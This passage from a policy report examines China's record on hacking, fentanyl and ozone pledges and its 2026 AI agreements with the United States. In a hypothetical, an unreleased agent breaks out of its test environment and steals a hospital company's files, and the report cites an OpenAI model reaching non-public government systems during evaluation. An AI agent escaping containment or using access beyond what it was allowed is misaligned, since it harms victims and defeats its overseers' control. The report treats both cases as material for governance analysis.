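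The main evidence on compliance comes from the private security firm FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked break-ins by 72 groups that the firm suspected of being based in China. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* puts the total at 262 successful break-ins over about three and a half years, 182 of them at American companies. Between the pledge and June 2016, only 13 groups were still breaking into organisations in the United States, Europe, Japan and China's neighbours.

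But much of the fall came before the pledge. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and a handful by the following year. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014.

FireEye offers several reasons for the change. Xi was reorganising the military and bringing its hackers under central control. Security researchers had exposed Chinese operations in 2013. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies in May 2014, and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit. The pledge may have reflected a change already under way as much as it caused one.

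MIT Technology Review reports another theory, that commercial theft was never a priority for the central government and that military units might have been stealing company secrets partly for their own profit. If so, the reorganisation fixed a control problem that Xi wanted to fix anyway, and keeping the promise meant giving up something he didn't much value. The case would then be weak evidence about how China treats promises that are hard to keep.

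Others doubted that hacking had fallen as far as the counts had. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. It cited figures from another security firm, Kaspersky, showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in early 2016. Fortune (2016) quoted an American official who was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying. FireEye had found that hackers broke into at least two American firms that year and left tools for later spying, but it saw no sign of stolen data.

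A second article in The Cipher Brief reported that many observers expected the change to be temporary, partly because China had never admitted to any past theft. They were largely right. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three men at a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens and other firms. In December 2018 they charged two more, whom they linked to the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security, over a hacking campaign that targeted dozens of technology companies and continued into that year. The American and British governments publicly accused China of breaking its commitments, which China denied.

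These cases suggest that much of the hacking had moved from the military to the civilian security ministry, its provincial offices and their contractors. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of one contractor, i-Soon. They alleged that the company sold stolen data to dozens of police and state security offices across China, and sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. Most of its known targets were governments, dissidents and others that the 2015 pledge did not cover, but contractors could sell stolen trade secrets in the same way.

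China's commitment on hacking most likely failed because Beijing lost the will to keep it. Hacking fell at first, which suggests that Beijing could restrain its hackers when it wanted to, but by 2018 a trade war had removed much of its reason to do so. Beijing's control was also incomplete, because a ministry bought work from freelancers, whom it controlled less closely than its own staff.

Compliance with the hacking pledge was easier to observe than many people had expected. Lawfare argues that security companies gave both governments evidence of progress that neither could easily have supplied itself. But the security company FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and a break-in alone doesn't prove that China violated the pledge. That depended on whether the government knew about the theft and whether the purpose was commercial, neither of which is visible on the victim's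 computer.

### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Xi promised President Trump at a meeting in December 2018 that China would control all variants of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths, as a single class. China had been listing variants one at a time, so chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal. The class-wide control took effect on 1 May 2019 and closed that loophole.

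China kept its fentanyl promise on paper and mostly in practice. Shipments of finished fentanyl from China to American buyers fell sharply. In November 2019 a court in Hebei province convicted nine people of smuggling the drug to the United States, in a case that began with an American tip.

But Chinese suppliers increasingly sold the ingredients to criminal groups in Mexico, which made the fentanyl themselves. Many of these precursor chemicals have legal uses, and the 2019 control covered the drugs but not all of their ingredients. When governments restricted one precursor, sellers could offer another from an earlier stage of production. American overdose deaths kept rising for several years after China kept its promise.

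China's later cooperation varied with the state of US-China relations. It suspended talks on drugs in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in November 2023 it agreed to resume them. It imposed controls on three more precursors in September 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs over fentanyl, then halved them that November after Xi agreed to do more. China also began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada.

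American overdose deaths had by then fallen steeply from their 2023 peak. Some drug researchers suspect that a shortage of precursors, possibly caused by Chinese action, contributed to the fall. Treatment, changes in drug use and pressure on the Mexican groups could also explain it, so it is hard to say how much credit China deserves.

The main weakness of this commitment was China's lack of will, at least to do anything beyond its original promise. By suspending drug talks over Taiwan, China treated cooperation as something to trade. Its capacity to enforce the commitment was also limited, because its chemical industry is huge and includes many small exporters. American customs officers could see finished fentanyl arriving by post, but it was much harder to tell what a drum of industrial chemicals bound for Mexico would be used for.

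### Limits of the comparison with AI

CFC-11 could be measured in Hawaii whether or not China cooperated, and its chemical identity was beyond dispute. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable that would show what the model can do or whether its developer tested it. Outsiders may be able to detect the data centre and heavy electricity use that a large training run requires, but the same building could be answering chatbot users' questions. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore need ways to produce the kind of evidence that atmospheric measurements provided for the ozone treaty.

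Hacking is a closer match, because victims hold some of the evidence. A foreign company could find signs that someone had used a Chinese model to attack it. But it would find them after the harm, and they would do little to show whether a developer had kept a promise about testing or about an unreleased model.

Beijing should find it easier to inspect AI developers than thousands of small foam factories, just as it found the 16 sources of carbon tetrachloride easier to watch. Only a small number of Chinese companies can train the most capable models, and the CAC already deals with them through model filing. The advantage of having few companies to inspect disappears once one of them publishes a model's weights. Illegal production left up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products in eastern China. The gas will leak for decades but eventually run out, whereas a published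 model can be copied indefinitely.

Beijing's willingness to act on CFC-11 may also be a poor guide to how it would act on AI. Foam makers had legal substitutes, and Chinese leaders did not consider cheap foam a source of national power. The State Council wants AI used throughout the economy, so a promise that slowed China's best developers would be much harder to keep than one that closed some hidden factories. The hacking and fentanyl cases are more relevant, since in both, cooperation weakened when relations with Washington worsened.

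Fentanyl also shows that a government can keep a promise without achieving its purpose if the promise is defined too narrowly. China needed a class-wide rule to stop chemists from redesigning one drug, and the trade then moved to ingredients outside the rule. Similarly, a limit on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might push developers towards methods that achieve the same abilities with less. AI developers change their methods faster than chemists do, and they could do so for ordinary commercial reasons without trying to evade the limit.

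Speed also matters in detecting violations. The five years between the first illegal CFC-11 emissions and the publication of evidence for them were tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly. A similar delay would be harder to tolerate for AI, which changes so fast that ChatGPT did not yet exist five years before December 2026.

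## China's commitments in international AI talks

China's international promises on AI are much vaguer than its obligation under the ozone treaty to stop producing a particular gas by a particular year. Since 2023 it has signed several declarations of principle and agreed to hold talks, but it has not publicly promised another government that Chinese companies will run a specific safety test or hold back a dangerous model.

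### What China has and has not signed

The table sorts the main texts by the type of commitment they contain. A principle states an aim, such as human control of AI. A procedure commits governments to meet, talk or set up a body. A checkable duty names an action that outsiders could confirm, such as reporting an accident within a day.

| Text | China's position | Main content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
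| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Issued by China | Human control of AI, testing by level of risk, a central role for the UN | Principle |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Identify the shared risks of the most advanced AI | Principle |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Supported both, led the second | Safe AI; help for developing countries | Principle |
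| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Not signed | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Procedure |
| Statement with the United States in Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Principle |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Inclusive, ethical and safe AI | Principle |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Issued by China | Risk testing, sharing of information on threats, emergency response | Principle, some procedure |
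| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2025 | Proposed by China | A body for cooperation on AI development and rules | Procedure |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary cooperation | Principle |
| AI dialogue with the United States, September 2026 | Agreed | Talks on risks and benefits, next due in November | Procedure, with a checkable date |
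| AI incident channel with the United States, September 2026 | Agreed | Set up a line of communication | Procedure |

China has been more willing to sign general texts about AI than texts that might lead to limits on particular models. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain, but did not back a plan the next day to test models before release. In Seoul six months later, it took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. It may have objected to risk thresholds, or to joining a process that the United States and its allies had largely designed.

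The United States has also been selective about which international AI statements it joins. It refused to sign the Paris statement, and in February 2026 neither it nor China joined a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

In the Lima statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment addresses the gravest danger raised in the talks, but it is narrow, because either military could still use AI to detect a missile launch or recommend a response. Outsiders can't verify compliance without access to some of the most secret systems in either country. The promise is probably easy for both sides to keep, since leaders and generals have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine.

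China's own plans are broader. The 2025 action plan called for sharing information on AI threats, 14 months before China agreed to the incident channel. But it was addressed to the whole world and set no deadline for any Chinese agency. On the day the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, but the proposal gave it no power to inspect laboratories.

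China also uses these texts to object to American policy. The 2023 initiative opposed exclusive groups of countries in AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that objection in November 2026, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

### Who represents China

Different parts of the Chinese government have handled these talks. A vice-minister of science and technology led the delegation to Bletchley. The foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva in May 2024 for the first government talks on AI between China and the United States. Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's North American department, brought officials from the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation came from the White House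 and the State Department.

In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

In 2026 the AI talks moved to the trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report on these economic talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in a single sentence at the end.

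On 8 October a reporter asked Mao when the new AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking China's "competent department" but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Evidently the foreign ministry either was not in charge of the dialogue or did not want to discuss who was.

A vice-premier can bring the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC together more easily than the head of a foreign ministry department, which should make an agreement easier to carry out inside China. But having a vice-premier lead the talks also puts AI safety in the same negotiation as tariffs and chips. China has suspended drug talks over an unrelated dispute before, and it could easily do the same with an AI dialogue attached to trade talks.

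### The September 2026 agreement

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 had already produced new channels for consultation. Fudan University (2026) argued that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which collects the views of several specialists, called the promise of the channels "uncertain".

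Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September led to a more specific agreement, and each government published its own account. The Chinese terms below come from Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and the American terms from the White House fact sheet, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
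|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Topics | Risks and benefits related to AI | Risks and benefits related to SI |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| Choice of term | Not mentioned | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |

The difference in wording is harmless if "super intelligence" (SI) is just Trump's name for AI. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own SI models, which suggests accidents with advanced systems. Under the Chinese wording, a wave of AI-made fake videos could also be an AI incident, and China's minister of state security has treated such videos as a major danger.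 An American official warned about such a wave might not understand why the warning had come through this channel.

Neither text explains what each side must report, how quickly, or to whom. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Chinese text separately commits the two militaries to soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication, so an AI failure in a military system could fall under either arrangement.

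A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urges the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need it.

Chinese officials and scholars spoke warmly of the agreement. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that the talks could give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership, according to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The foreign ministry was more careful to keep other countries involved. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the dialogue but also stressed the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

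### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the plans included sharing methods for testing models and creating the alert channel. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) describes the channel as one the Americans hoped to build with China, which suggests it was not yet working.

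Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention any session of the AI dialogue or progress in it.

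The next day, however, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action and that AI should not be allowed to start one by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether China considers itself bound by anything new.

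The leaders discussed AI in November, but there is no good public evidence that officials held the promised dialogue. Neither government seems to have named a delegation leader for a separate session or published a result. He Lifeng and Bessent had led the September talks, and they or their staff may have met privately around the summit. If no session took place, the two governments missed the only deadline in their agreement. That would show little about China in particular, because either side could have caused the delay.

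### A hypothetical incident in Hangzhou

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent breaks out of its test environment, exploits an unknown flaw in widely used server software and copies files from an American hospital company.

A milder version of this has already happened to an American developer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

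Under China's AI rules, the CAC might not learn of the Hangzhou incident. The 2023 measures exempt models not offered to the public, and their reporting duty concerns illegal content. The laboratory would not have filed the agent either, so officials might not know it existed.

The most likely route is the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. Under these rules, an ordinary company has four hours to report a serious enough incident to its provincial CAC office, but seriousness depends on measures such as financial losses, interrupted services and leaked personal data. In this case the laboratory's own network still works and the victims are abroad, so a manager could honestly conclude that there was nothing to report. A manager who feared punishment could use the same reasoning as an excuse not to report.

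If the laboratory did report, the information would have to pass through several more hands.

| Step | Who would act | Basis | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The laboratory | Cybersecurity incident rules | It decides that harm abroad doesn't count |
| Tell Beijing | Zhejiang's CAC office | The same rules, for the gravest incidents | It underestimates the incident or protects a local company |
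| Work out what happened | Central CAC, probably with MIIT, the police and the state security ministry | Their existing powers | They disagree, or want to keep the software flaw secret |
| Authorise disclosure | Probably He Lifeng or the leaders above | No published procedure | Nobody wants to take responsibility |
| Warn Washington | An unnamed contact | September agreement | No agreed format, deadline or recipient |

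The laboratory would risk breaking Chinese law if it contacted Washington directly. A 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities bars people who find an unpublished flaw from disclosing it to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Data Security Law also requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign police or courts.

Authorisation is probably the step most likely to fail. A warning would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model capable of breaking into protected systems. It would also identify China as the source of an intrusion that American investigators might otherwise never trace. But if they did trace it to Hangzhou, an early explanation could stop them from treating it as an attack by the Chinese state. Chinese leaders would therefore have the most reason to send a warning when they expected the Americans to find out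 anyway.

American officials might not believe even a prompt and honest warning, because China's record on commercial hacking would give them reason to suspect a cover story. They would want the agent's instructions and activity logs, and perhaps access to the model, but the agreement does not provide for any of these.

The process would be easier for a chatbot already in public use, because the CAC would know the company, hold its filing documents and have a provincial office used to dealing with it. But the agreement's most important cases may involve models that are too new or too dangerous to release.

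### What verification would require of Chinese agencies

The two governments could verify some commitments without inspections. For example, they could send each other test messages every month, and each would know immediately whether the other had answered. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

A limit on training powerful models would require much more. In a detailed 2023 proposal, the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested using the chips themselves to record evidence:

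1. During training, the chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and code it used.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of the chips and repeat parts of the recorded training to see whether they get the same fingerprints.
4. Governments track large stocks of advanced chips so that a developer can't train a model secretly somewhere else.

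No Chinese agency seems to have all the powers this would require. The NDRC and MIIT, which oversee much of the computing industry, would have to compile an inventory of advanced chips. Showing a complete inventory to American officials would be awkward because it would include any chips that companies had obtained in breach of American export limits.

The CAC or another regulator would also need clear authority to enter a laboratory and examine an unreleased model. A national AI law could provide that authority, but a departmental rule might not be enough. The security agencies would have to accept foreign inspectors or monitoring equipment that both governments trusted. The military would probably refuse to open its data centres, which would leave a large gap in any limit on training.

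An agreement based on what models can do would need fewer chip inspections, but the two governments would have to agree on more about testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT could run the tests. But China has no official pass mark for severe risks, so the governments would have to negotiate one or accept each other's judgement.

### The debate on credibility

The optimistic argument is that China's domestic rules show it can make AI companies obey. Companies file their chatbots before launch, and some withdrew user-made characters rather than adapt them to the rule on AI companions. This compliance and the small number of advanced-model developers to watch make a strong case that Beijing could enforce a clear order, such as a ban on releasing a particular model.

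Sceptics reply that these rules mainly show control of content. Officials test what a public chatbot tells Chinese users, but have much less practice judging whether an unreleased agent could escape or help someone make a weapon. The Hangzhou example supports this view, because the duties Chinese companies know best would barely apply to it.

But some of the capacity would transfer, because model filing has given the CAC contacts at every major developer. The CAC would still need technical experts and a clear instruction from the leadership. A government can supply both faster than it can build a nationwide enforcement system. It is harder to judge whether the leadership would give that instruction if it meant slowing China's best companies.

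Chinese officials have good reasons to doubt American promises too. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. American evaluation of new models is currently voluntary. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

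Three days before Trump and Xi met at that summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new limits and political changes in Washington could strain the détente. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether sharing information about a dangerous model would lead to cooperation or to another export restriction.

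There are equally serious doubts about whether the United States and China would keep an agreement, but for different reasons. The United States may lack the legal authority to make its companies report an accident, and a new president can abandon what the last one agreed to. China has more power over its companies, but its decisions are harder to see from outside. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose a broken promise sooner than their Chinese counterparts could.

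Mutual distrust is less of an obstacle to an incident channel than to a limit on training, because a government can send a warning without giving up a model or a competitive advantage. It still has to trust the recipient not to exploit the information. The trade truce accompanying the AI talks expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government's September text guarantees that the channel would stay open if the truce collapsed.
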